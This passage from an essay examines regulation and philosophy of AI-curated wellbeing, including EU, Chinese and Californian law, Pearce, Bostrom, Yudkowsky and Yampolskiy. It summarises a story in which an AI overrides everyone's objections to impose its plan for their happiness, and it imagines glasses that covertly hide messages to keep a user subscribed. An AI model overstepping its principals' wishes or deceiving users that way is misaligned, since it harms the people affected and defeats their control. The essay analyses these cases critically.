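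Moving decisions from a company to a community does not make them less paternalistic for the person they affect. In the homeschooling example, a parent buys the package that a child has to use. Parents have always chosen much of what children learn, but a child with strict parents can usually still find a library or a friend with other ideas. A system that filtered everything the child saw and heard could block those sources too.

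In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas objected partly because the court had not asked most of the children what they wanted. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin later argued that the girls and women who most need to leave a community are often the least able to, since they may have had less education and may depend on the group for money and family.

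Suppose the widow's in-laws belong to a community that buys one setting for all its members, and this setting hides messages from outsiders for a year of mourning. She might welcome it. But if refusing meant losing her home or contact with her nieces, her acceptance would be weak evidence that she wanted it. The scheme therefore needs conditions that no community can remove. Members should know that the setting is on, be able to see what else is available, and keep their data and devices if they leave. Children should get more say as they grow older. Some communities would see even these conditions as an attack on their way of life, and they would be right that the conditions are not neutral.

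Steerable pluralism lets people choose a perspective only within "safe boundaries", which someone has to set, and the companies that train the base models would decide much of what lies inside them. Laukkonen and colleagues want the system to rest on values that leave room for liberty and pluralism. They admit that any approach to alignment starts from some cultural viewpoint and that some people will consider the result harmful. I find their liberal starting point easier to defend than the alternatives, but a community that puts obedience above choice has not agreed to it.

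Public consultation has so far had the least effect on limits of this kind. OpenAI said that the more authority a rule had, the less likely it was to adopt a change to it from its survey, and its root rules have the most authority. The widow might therefore be able to choose among forty ways to mourn but have no say over whether a provider may secretly hide a message from her. A public vote could forbid this for every provider only if an institution, such as a legislature or a court, could enforce the ban.

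## When the law sets the limits

Lawmakers can bind every provider at once, either by setting a legal floor or by imposing an official ideal of the good life. A floor forbids certain harms or methods and otherwise leaves people to live as they like. For example, a law could require companies to disclose what their filters hide. Lawmakers impose an ideal when they also decide what systems must promote, as they would if they required the glasses to get every mourner back to work within three months.

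Many rules lie between these, and they can be ranked by how much people would have to agree about the good life before they could all accept them. A duty to disclose requires little such agreement, since people who think mourning should be brief and people who think it should last for years could both accept it. Defenders of state neutrality, such as Rawls, would prefer the law to stay close to rules of this kind.

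### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all be met. Someone must sell, deploy or use an AI system. The system must use "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The Act's introductory recitals mention virtual reality and brain–machine interfaces because these give a provider more control over what a person perceives.

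The harm condition excludes many cases. Suppose the glasses hid a message that the widow's mother-in-law had sent her, so that the widow would renew her subscription. The company would have deceived her and perhaps changed her decision, but a month's fee is hardly significant harm. If hiding messages for months left her isolated and severely depressed, the harm would probably qualify, but a regulator would have to show that the glasses had caused it or were likely to.

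The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treat the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm as separate elements. They tell regulators to consider how severe and lasting a harm is, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the people are. Two of their examples resemble the widow's case. A music service that detects listeners' moods and limits their exposure to depressing songs is outside the ban because it is unlikely to harm them significantly. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is also outside the ban, because the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort.

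The smoking example involves a judgement about wellbeing that few people would dispute. It also shows that Article 5 does not forbid all covert influence. Article 5 would probably allow a secret filter that helped the widow sleep, although the filter fails London and Heidari's test because the company could have told her about it. Article 5 sets a minimum standard that is low for anyone whose main objection is to deception, though data and consumer protection laws might still prohibit the filter.

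### The option to switch off profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act contains a rule that assumes much less about wellbeing. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that is "not based on profiling", meaning that it doesn't use personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that China's 2022 regulations on recommendation algorithms similarly require an option to turn personalisation off. The two governments have very different ideas of a good society, so the similarity suggests that such a rule needs little agreement about what a good society is.

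The option has limits, since the platform still decides what replaces the personalised feed and could rank posts by popularity. The platform could also make the choice tedious. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept switching people back to the personalised feed, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to preserve users' choice. Meta appealed.

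The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce certain risks, including "serious negative consequences" for people's physical and mental wellbeing. It does not define wellbeing, so companies make the first judgement and the European Commission reviews it. In July 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram may be breaking the Act with features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. A company can contest preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

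### The planned Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the proposal's general ban on interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban would cover any business with an online interface, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after the Act entered into force.

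Two of its definitions would matter for curated experience. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". A regulator could therefore object to a trick that kept the widow wearing her glasses, even if she bought nothing. The proposal would also count people as vulnerable because of a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgement, which could include a recent bereavement.

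The proposal and a separate one on children, the KIDS Act, are also among the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative part of an EU law, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). Adults could switch off certain features that encourage excessive use. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists autoplay, unprompted notifications, streaks (rewards for daily use) and simulated relationships. A company that broke these rules would be acting unfairly even if nobody could show that it had distorted a decision, according to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*.

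Some members of the European Parliament want the features to be off by default. Kathleen Van Brempt told The Brussels Times that an "off" switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on users, while the apps' design undermines their ability to choose. In the YouTube Shorts trial, people hardly ever used controls kept on a separate page, which supports her practical point. But the Commission's version has the advantage that officials need only list the features, while each person decides how much use is too much.

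### China's rules on human-like companions

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, education and work tools. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article.

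Providers may not flatter users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not manipulate users' emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions against their interests. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder that AI is generating the conversation. It must also remind every user about the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to delay them.

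If a user's emotions swing to an extreme, the provider must also generate calming content and encourage her to seek help. If her life appears to be in danger, it must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact. Intervening to prevent suicide requires little agreement about what makes a good life, but the duty to calm people requires more, because a mourner who believes in weeping loudly for the dead could trigger it without being in danger.

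City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the measures, shows where they come close to setting an official ideal of wellbeing. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a service's goal to replace social interaction, control users' minds or induce dependence. An adult who would rather talk to a machine than to people may see replacing social interaction as the reason she pays for the service. The measures also commit the state to encouraging services that strive upwards and seek the good.

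The measures also prohibit content that violates core socialist values and require training data to conform to them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI impose a broader duty to uphold these values. The twelve values, which the Communist Party set out in 2012, include patriotism, harmony, dedication to one's work, freedom and equality. The state thus decides which ideals a chatbot may not contradict, and users cannot opt out. But the duty restricts what a system may generate more than it defines how happy users should be.

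Companies reacted before the authorities had to punish anyone. AP's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were among those that shut down companion services. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and never got to say goodbye. Other users had companions that recreated dead relatives, so the shutdown may have felt like a second bereavement to some of them.

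The measures do not ban companions for adults, and they require advance notice when a service closes, if notice is possible. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for companies of this size, though the authorities can order a service to stop. The companies may have decided that a vague ban on inducing dependence was too risky to test. If so, a rule meant to prevent emotional harm caused some, and regulators should count that harm when they judge whether the rule works. One woman told AP she suspected that the government wanted women to have more children. AP reports that this suspicion is widespread but gives no evidence for it. Still, people can reasonably ask whose purposes a wellbeing rule serves when the state also has a view on how they should form families.

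California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, gives adults more freedom and does not stop them from making a chatbot their only friend. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed an earlier draft's restriction on "variable rewards", the kind of unpredictable rewards that keep gamblers playing.

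In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, the Fudan University researcher 辛 (2026) compared this law and a similar one in New York with the draft of China's measures. According to 辛, the American laws let users shape their relationships with AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's approach treats users as vulnerable and builds values into the design. This contrast holds for adults but is much weaker for children.

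### Protecting the mind

Some lawmakers have tried to protect the mind directly, without listing harmful products. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires legislators to specially protect brain activity and the information it produces.

Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's neurorights amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, had bought a brain-recording headset from the US company Emotiv. The company stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without a paid licence. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data, without requiring him to show that the headset had made him unhappy, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. It also held that using such data for research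 requires the person's specific consent.

Whether mental integrity sets a minimum standard depends on how the law defines it. The bioethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a right against unauthorised changes to a person's "neural computation" that could directly harm her. Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, drops the requirement of harm. Under his definition, nobody may read, spread or alter a person's mental states or brain data without her consent in order to condition her "in any way".

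Lavazza's version would protect the widow from a secret filter that made her calmer, which Article 5 probably would not. It would also spare officials from deciding whether calm is good for her. But it may cover too much, because advertisements, sermons and sad films all alter people's mental states, often on purpose. A court would have to distinguish these from the glasses, perhaps by asking whether she could see what was acting on her. Lavazza also wants neural devices to detect and stop unauthorised changes. Engineers building a brain implant that adjusts its own current would first need to specify which changes the patient had authorised.

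In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and protection of mental privacy, and advises against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity. It also warns against non-medical use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing. The recommendation does not bind governments, so its effect depends on the laws they pass.

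### Rules for children

Lawmakers are much more willing to decide what is good for children than for adults. China forbids providers to offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or family member. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like companion, and parents must be able to limit spending, block characters and see a summary of the child's use. In California, chatbot operators must give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexual material.

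The Digital Fairness Act would ban selling minors random rewards, such as loot boxes, and would disable paid virtual currencies for them until a parent approves. According to Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*, the UK has announced a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that offer romantic or sexualised companionship, and since December 2025 Australia has required social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

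Feinberg, who defended soft paternalism, argued in 1980 that a child has a "right to an open future", so adults should not close off choices that she will be entitled to make when she grows up. This argument stays fairly close to a minimum standard, and it supports limits on a system that could shape a child's tastes before she has tried much else. It less clearly supports China's ban for a 17-year-old, who might talk to a virtual partner for a month and lose interest. The ban reflects a view about which relationships young people ought to have. That view may be right, and Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only with AI and not with real people. But a survey of what children say they want cannot show how chatbots affected them.

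These rules also depend on knowing who is a child. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no effective age check. Global Times reports that some minors in China have already found ways around the safeguards. Stricter checks would catch more of these minors but also make adults hand over more personal data.

### Can a floor avoid ruling on happiness?

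A floor is attractive because officials need not say what makes people happy. Laukkonen and colleagues agree that avoiding harm is easier to measure and to justify across different values than promoting flourishing. But lawmakers still have to define harm, manipulation and dependence.

Dependence shows the difficulty best. The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether absorbing books and television are addictive too. A hedonist could answer that use is excessive when it causes more suffering than pleasure. On a desire theory, it is excessive when the user wants to cut down. China's reference to damaged relationships fits an objective-list theory, since it could apply to someone who is content and has no wish to stop. Different people would count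 as dependent under each definition, and Li Linlin might count under only one.

Harm has similar problems. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the Commission's estimate that its consumer proposals would prevent €13.7 billion of losses a year includes the value of lost time. To call an evening of scrolling lost, someone has to judge that it was worth less than what would have replaced it. Article 5's test for manipulation also depends on a view of wellbeing, though it seems more neutral. The test is whether a technique impaired an informed decision, and a strict hedonist has no reason to value informed decisions for their own sake.

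ITIF's objection therefore refutes the claim that a floor is neutral, but not the case for having one. People with very different ideas of happiness can agree that a chatbot should not encourage suicide, and that a company should not hide a user's messages to sell her a subscription. They are much less likely to agree on how many friends a person should have. Lawmakers can also rely less on disputed terms by letting users decide, as the EU's proposed switches do. This works as long as users can still judge what the system is doing to them.

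### An environment that narrows what people want

Suppose two years later the widow spends most evenings in an immersive generated world. She sleeps well, sees her sister on Sundays, pays a modest fee and can leave whenever she likes. She knows an AI runs it, and she agreed to the terms. The system gives her more of whatever she settles into fastest. She is very satisfied, though she has gradually lost interest in singing, travel and arguing about politics, which she used to love.

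| Rule | Would it stop this? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not | No clear deception and no significant harm |
| Digital Services Act, profiling option | No | At most, it gives her another version to choose |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Probably not | She could switch some features off but doesn't want to |
| China's companion measures | Only in some cases | They apply if the world offers emotional companionship and the provider aims to replace social contact or induce dependence |
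| California's companion law | No | She is an adult and knows that she is dealing with an AI |
| Mental integrity, Lavazza's definition | Probably not | She consented |

China's measures come closest, because they rest on the assumption that real relationships belong in a good life, but they don't cover singing or travel. A regulator who wanted to forbid the narrowing itself would have to decide how varied her life ought to be. By the same standard, the regulator would also have to condemn the life of a nun or a concert pianist, which may be narrower than hers.

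The nun and the pianist usually know what they are giving up, but the widow agreed only to enter the world, not to lose her other interests. Lawmakers could act on that difference without ranking ways of life. They could require the provider to track the range of things she chooses, tell her when it shrinks, and ask for her consent again after some time away. Independent auditors could compare users with similar people who had never entered, because any one woman might have stopped singing anyway.

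I would count these duties among the minimum protections, because the others depend on her ability to judge and refuse what the system offers. The duties would not guarantee her a wider life, because she might read the notice, spend a month outside, sing with her old choir twice and still decide to go back in.

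## Proposals to redesign human happiness

The widow lost interest in singing and travel as a side effect of a system built to please her, but some writers think people should change their own capacity for happiness on purpose. The philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association together in 1998, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *David Pearce*. Each has described a future in which technology can make that change. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about how such a future could go wrong even under a well-meaning AI. Pearce argues for a policy, Bostrom explores a supposition, and Yudkowsky makes part of his case through fiction.

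### Pearce's gradients of bliss

David Pearce believes that better surroundings cannot make people much happier for long. After good or bad events, people tend to drift back towards their hedonic set-point, a level of mood that is partly inherited. In *The Abolitionist Project* (HedWeb, 2007), a talk on his website, he predicts that even eternal youth, unlimited wealth and immersive virtual reality would leave humans about as happy as hunter-gatherers, unless people also altered the brain's reward pathways. If he is right, curating what a person sees could lift their mood only for a while, whatever criteria the system used.

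Pearce admits that this is difficult to prove, and part of his evidence is weak. He cites studies suggesting that people paralysed in accidents are as happy six months later as they were before. But in 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas analysed large German and British surveys that followed people over time, and found that life satisfaction fell after a disability and mostly stayed lower. Twin studies support Pearce's other premise, that some people inherit a more cheerful temperament than others.

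Pearce therefore wants to raise the set-point. He rejects "wireheading", the constant stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, at least for the foreseeable future, because people in uniform bliss would not respond to events around them or want to raise children. He sees a use for better drugs, whose effects people could reverse, but doubts that anyone wants to medicate every child from birth. He prefers a genetic method, modelled on "hyperthymic" people, who are exceptionally happy nearly all the time without being manic and tend to be energetic and productive.

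Hyperthymic people still have better and worse days, and Pearce would keep this variation because it carries information. He calls the result "gradients of bliss". In an online discussion he contrasted a present range of about −10 to +10 with a future one of +70 to +100, where zero is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The simplest conversion between the two would be:

new mood = 85 + 1.5 × old mood

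One proposal would make every experience feel better while keeping experiences in the same order. A burnt hand would move from −10 to 70 on a scale of how good experiences feel, a dull hour from 0 to 85, and the best day of someone's life from +10 to 100. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven would still prefer Mozart. A widow would feel worse on the anniversary of her partner's death than on other days, but better than anyone feels now.

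Pearce lists grief among the pains he wants to end. He thinks people could keep "functional analogues" of pain, anxiety and guilt, which would serve the same purposes without hurting. This is plausible for the pain of a burn, whose main use is to make us move our hand, but less so for grief, because some people think that being hurt by a death is part of having loved the person. They might see a mild dip in bliss as a different emotion.

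The psychologist Brock Bastian doubts that the analogues would work even as warnings. In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (Pearce and Bastian, 2020), he argues that a fall in pleasure makes people less keen to approach something, while sudden pain makes them pull away from it. The conversion above would preserve every ranking but remove the point at which people want an experience to stop. Bastian also argues that happiness is relative, so people would get used to bliss and might find its lower levels uncomfortable.

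Pearce answers the point about relativity well by noting that people who have been depressed all their lives suffer badly, although they have no happiness to compare it with. His answer to the point about warnings is weaker. He points to the few people who almost always feel some degree of wellbeing, but one of them, Jo Cameron, illustrates the risk. Cameron, a Scottish woman whom researchers described in 2019, has a rare mutation and feels almost no pain and very little anxiety. She is cheerful, but she often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled the burn. Pearce wants prostheses to eventually pull the hand away from harm, with a manual override. Until then, he wants to reduce pain without abolishing it.

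### Choosing for children who do not yet exist

Under Pearce's proposal, adults could choose for themselves. He says nobody will be dragged "off to the pleasure chambers", and he asks critics how much suffering they would force on people who want to be rid of it. But most of the change would come through parents using preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which a clinic tests IVF embryos and the parents decide which to implant. The Dish's *Engineering The Pain Away* (2012) quotes Pearce recommending "low pain" variants of SCN9A, a gene that affects pain sensitivity. In *Can Science Abolish Suffering?* (HedWeb, 2013), he adds variants of COMT, which he links to a higher set-point.

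The evidence is much stronger for SCN9A than for COMT. People with no working copy of SCN9A feel no pain, so its role is clear. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 genes, including COMT, in very large samples and found that as a group they were no more strongly linked to depression than genes chosen at random. Temperament seems to depend on many genes with small effects, so parents who picked an embryo for its COMT variant would probably gain little.

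Pearce opposes both legislation and corporate control, and wants all parents to have free access to screening. This resembles the "genetic supermarket" that Nozick imagined in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick, quoted in Singer's *Shopping at the Genetic Supermarket*, says its virtue is that it "involves no centralized decision fixing the future of human type(s)". That deals with the objection about concentrated authority, provided parents do not all buy what one company recommends, but it still gives the child no choice.

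Pearce replies that nobody consents to the genes they get now, either. He calls ordinary reproduction "genetic roulette" and every child an experiment. *Genetic Enhancement and Parental Obligation* describes a related argument in bioethics, that prospective parents can no longer avoid decisions affecting their children's innate characteristics, since declining an available test is also a decision.

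This refutes the claim that only the selected or edited child lacks consent, but it does not show that parents may choose whatever they like. Parents cannot ask the child beforehand, so they might consider whether the child could later reasonably object. Nobody would object to having been spared cystic fibrosis. A raised happiness set-point is harder to judge this way, because a naturally contented child may be less inclined to object to anything.

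Leaving genes to chance also has one advantage over choosing them, because its mistakes are mostly independent. A random combination of genes that causes trouble in one child out of a hundred leaves the other ninety-nine unaffected. But if most parents choose the same variant and it turns out to blunt people's sense of danger, most of a generation will have the problem, just as a developer's mistaken default reaches most users at once.

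The child's grounds for complaint also depend on the method. When parents select one embryo over another, the child would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard for her to claim that they made her worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. When a doctor edits an embryo, the same child would otherwise have had a different temperament, so she can complain about the change. Pearce expects parents to start with selection and move on to designed embryos, so their duty to justify the choice would grow over time.

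None of these proposals is close to being realized. Pearce (2026) concedes that his original talk showed "perhaps excessive confidence" about the pace of change, though he believes the argument has become stronger. He also wants to extend the project to wild animals, which could not choose or refuse bliss.

### Bostrom's solved world

Pearce asks how people could get rid of suffering. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers what they would do afterwards. He supposes that humanity has built superintelligence "safely and ethically" and used it well, that machines do everything better than people, and that human nature has become "fully malleable". Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that exercise would be pointless in such a world because tiny robots could condition a person's body while she sleeps. Study would be pointless too, because an AI could edit a skill straight into her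 brain. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy", as opposed to the shallow kind, in which people merely have no jobs.

The book consists of fictional lectures, and Bostrom leaves many questions open, but Hammerton finds him optimistic overall. People could feel intense pleasure and experience "heartrending beauty" with minds much better able to appreciate it. They could also have "artificial purpose", goals that someone sets to give them something to strive for.

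Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, presents proposals for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Someone who thinks bliss on demand is cheating can study great art, with a mind upgraded to understand it. Someone who finds that too passive can climb Everest on foot, since helicopters don't spoil the climb today. If she wants to make a difference to another person, a friend could arrange to be sad unless she reaches the top, though Alexander finds this gimmicky. If she wants a purpose that nobody invented for her benefit, she can honour her ancestors or keep a religious fast, because a machine cannot do either for her.

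Bostrom also considers whether such a life would have meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory requires a meaningful life to produce something of value, which people in deep utopia could not do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good things around them would not be enough. Hammerton finds this at least plausible, but objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one kind of value against another. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether more beauty makes up for less meaning. A system asked to arrange someone's life would need weights for these values, or would have to let that person choose between them.

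Bostrom can reasonably assume good government in a thought experiment meant to examine what people value under extreme conditions. But the assumption leaves out the question of who decides, which his specific proposals raise again. He suggests zones without the protections of utopia, where a climber can fall to her death. Alexander asks what should happen if she lies in a crevasse shouting that she has changed her mind. Someone has to decide beforehand whether to rescue her, and whether anyone may sign away the right to be rescued. Alexander remarks that Bostrom barely mentions politics.

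In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the world would not stay solved. He points out that technology cannot give everyone first place in a contest or control over everyone else. Bostrom discusses both limits, but Schwitzgebel thinks he underplays them. Resources are also finite, and any group of people or AIs that keeps multiplying will eventually outgrow them. At a fixed speed of expansion, the space within reach grows eightfold between year 10,000 and year 20,000, while a population that doubles every 1,000 years grows 1,024-fold.

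Schwitzgebel concludes that competition, which need not be hostile, would give people something to strive for. The implications for government are less cheerful, because the abundance will end unless somebody limits reproduction and divides up the land. Any rule for doing so would favour some ways of life over others, such as small families over large ones. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls a near-ideal future "fragile", partly because its value may be the product of several factors. If five factors each reached 80% of their best level, the product would be only 33% of its maximum. On that view, good government is one of the things a utopia needs, and failing at it could waste much of what the technology made possible.

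### Yudkowsky's Fun Theory

Yudkowsky's Fun Theory essays, mostly from late 2008 and early 2009, are about what would make a very good future worth living in. He thinks people value many things, including challenge, learning and other people, and that a future designed to maximise happiness alone would lose most of them. He also thinks people need to steer their own lives, which a powerful helper could make harder.

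*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives an example with money. An AI wants a man to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250. He seems to have earned nearly all of it. But had he been going to earn nothing, the AI would have given him the full million. If *w* is what he earns, he ends up with:

the larger of *w* and $1,000,000

If he earns less than a million dollars, his work makes no difference to how much he ends up with. If an AI instead gave him a flat $1,000,000 and left him alone, he would have *w* + $1,000,000. This would help him far more, and every dollar he earned would still add to his total. Yudkowsky concludes that the second AI constrains the man's future less. By this standard, glasses that topped up the widow's mood to a fixed level each evening would do more harm than a better street to live in, because she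 would end the evening feeling the same whatever she did.

Yudkowsky compares his solution to a legal system, in which courts follow precedent so that people can predict the law and plan around it. He suggests that a superintelligence could help by giving people a world that has better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and is "free of meddling gods beyond that". He would also change people's surroundings before changing people. One reader objected that rules good enough to improve on nature might be too complicated for anyone to follow, and would in practice be another mind running the world. Yudkowsky accepts that the world must be predictable to humans, and that it would not be if smarter minds meddled in it.

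In "Devil's Offers", from December 2008, Yudkowsky discusses a science fiction novel by John C. Wright in which superintelligent machines grant any peaceful request an adult makes, including surgery on his own mind. One rash moment can destroy a person, and the law forbids anyone to cure him against his will. When he was younger, Yudkowsky thought a benevolent superintelligence should offer people many such choices. He now thinks it may be right to withhold some of them, because nobody should need perfect self-control every day for centuries.

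He would not forbid the acts themselves. People could still edit their own brains if they learned enough neuroscience to do it unaided, and for the most dangerous edits they might have to make the scientific discoveries themselves. A government might ban some textbooks. He hopes that anyone clever enough to do such things will by then be wise enough not to. He compares the arrangement to gravity, which kills people but is not a form of tyranny.

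The pain patient who stimulated herself all day shows that the danger he describes is real, but his barrier selects for scientific talent, which is the wrong quality. Brilliant people can be reckless, and a cautious person with no gift for science might have good reasons to want the edit. The man in Tübingen who asked to be "a little happier" would have had to become a neurosurgeon to get it. The comparison with gravity also fails for withheld textbooks, because somebody decided to withhold them and could decide otherwise. A waiting period, an independent adviser and a trial would test whether a person really wanted the edit, and would keep the knowledge public so that others could check the decision.

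In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), an AI is built to put people's happiness first, with 107 precautions, including one against tampering with their minds. The AI ends ageing, then moves all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and creates ideal partners for both groups. It expects humanity to be considerably happier within about a week. Stephen, who loves his wife, tells it to stop. The AI agrees that people would never have wanted this, but no precaution requires it to heed their objections. Its maker deliberately left that out because people can be wrong about what will make them happy.

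One precaution shuts the AI down when 90% of humanity wants it dead, which happens within minutes. The story shows two faults in this design, since nobody had a say before the AI acted and the vote that removed it could not undo its changes. Some readers replied that the new world did not sound so bad, and in a few years Stephen might agree with them.

### When satisfaction can be edited

If Stephen did agree, that would not show that the AI had been right. His case is mild, since the AI left his mind alone. Existing systems already shift people's preferences gradually, but a technology that sets the capacity for satisfaction directly could make people content with almost anything, and their contentment would no longer be evidence. Probability theory shows why:

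odds after asking = odds before × (chance of satisfaction if the change was good ÷ chance of satisfaction if it was bad)

Suppose 80% of people who make a good career change are satisfied with it, and 20% of people who make a bad one are too. Learning that someone is satisfied then multiplies the odds that her change was good by four. If an edit to the brain satisfies 99% of people whether or not it was good for them, a person's satisfaction doesn't change the odds that the edit was good for her. Neither does a complaint, because 1% of people would be dissatisfied in both cases.

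All three writers describe changes to people that would also alter how those people judge the changes. Pearce thinks a hyperthymic civilisation would be unlikely to go back to having children who suffer. He is probably right, but we would expect that whether or not the change had been wise. Bostrom suggests that if people ever ran out of interesting art, they could adjust what they found interesting, and the AI in Yudkowsky's story is confident that its victims will soon be happier.

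A hedonist can answer that an edit that reliably produces pleasure is good, and that the edited person's opinion isn't needed as further evidence. Pearce can also reply that his proposal would change how people feel but leave their values intact, so they could still criticise the change. But he would personally like to alter preferences too, to make people more empathetic, and someone whose happiness never drops below 70 on his scale may find little reason to complain.

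The same difficulty applies to leaving human happiness as it is. Our present capacity for satisfaction evolved because it helped spread genes, not because it was good for us. In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test", under which anyone who opposes both raising and lowering people's average mood should explain why the present level is right. There may be a good reason, such as the value of fear in a dangerous world, but familiarity is not enough. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that even a successful future would shock people who arrived without time to adapt. Their horror and the inhabitants' contentment would therefore both be weak evidence of whether that future was good.

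The best test for an adult requires the edit to be reversible. She could try it, go back to her old state and give her opinion of it in each state.

| While edited | After going back | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | Keep it | Good evidence for the edit |
| Keep it | Undo it | Each state favours itself, so neither answer settles the matter |
| Undo it | Undo it | Strong evidence against the edit |
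| Undo it | Keep it | Her answers are unstable, so try again for longer |

A person trying such an edit would have to agree in advance to return to her original state, because she might refuse once edited. The trial would also be less reliable if the edit had lasting effects after she returned. Such a trial is possible with drugs and implants but not with genes chosen before birth. Pearce has argued that germline changes are reversible because a later generation could change the default again. That would not help the person who already has the genes, which is a reason to try any change in consenting adults first.

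Yudkowsky favours gradual change because it lets people stop before a mistake becomes large. But it has a weakness if each step needs approval only from the person already changed by the last one. Suppose someone will accept any edit that reduces her interest in other people by no more than 5%. After twenty 5% reductions she has about 36% of it left, though she never agreed to lose that much. She should therefore compare each proposed step with a record of what she cared about at the start, and explain the total difference.

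Keeping some people unmodified would provide a comparison that edited people cannot. Alexander wonders whether the deep utopians would have their own Amish, living with hunger and hard work. Such a community could notice if the others had stopped recognising danger, caring for one another or disagreeing with whoever ran the machines. These behaviours don't depend on how satisfied anyone feels, so they would remain useful measures after satisfaction stopped being one. The unmodified might be prejudiced against their neighbours, and they would need land and a share of political power for their warnings to matter.

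Pearce would ask whether it is fair to keep children in pain so that others have someone to compare themselves with. Requiring this would be unfair, but adults could volunteer to remain unmodified. Their children could decide for themselves when they grew up, provided some version of the change still worked on adults. Until then, they would live with a range of feeling their parents had chosen.

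## Proposals to give each person a separate simulated world

Edited and unmodified people would still have to share land, laws and resources. In *Personal Universes* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy suggested avoiding the compromises this requires by giving each person their own simulated universe.

### One universe each

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, divides the problem of aligning a powerful AI with human values into three parts: learning what each person values, combining these values in a way that everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that researchers will solve the first part, and he leaves aside how to encode values in a machine. He drops the second part because he thinks nobody can combine values without sacrificing some people's interests, partly because of results such as Arrow's impossibility theorem.

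Under his proposal, a superintelligent AI would run a separate simulated universe for each person, detailed enough that the person could not tell it from physical reality. The AI would keep adjusting each universe to what that person would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, a personal version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The other people in it would be characters without consciousness, although real people could visit.

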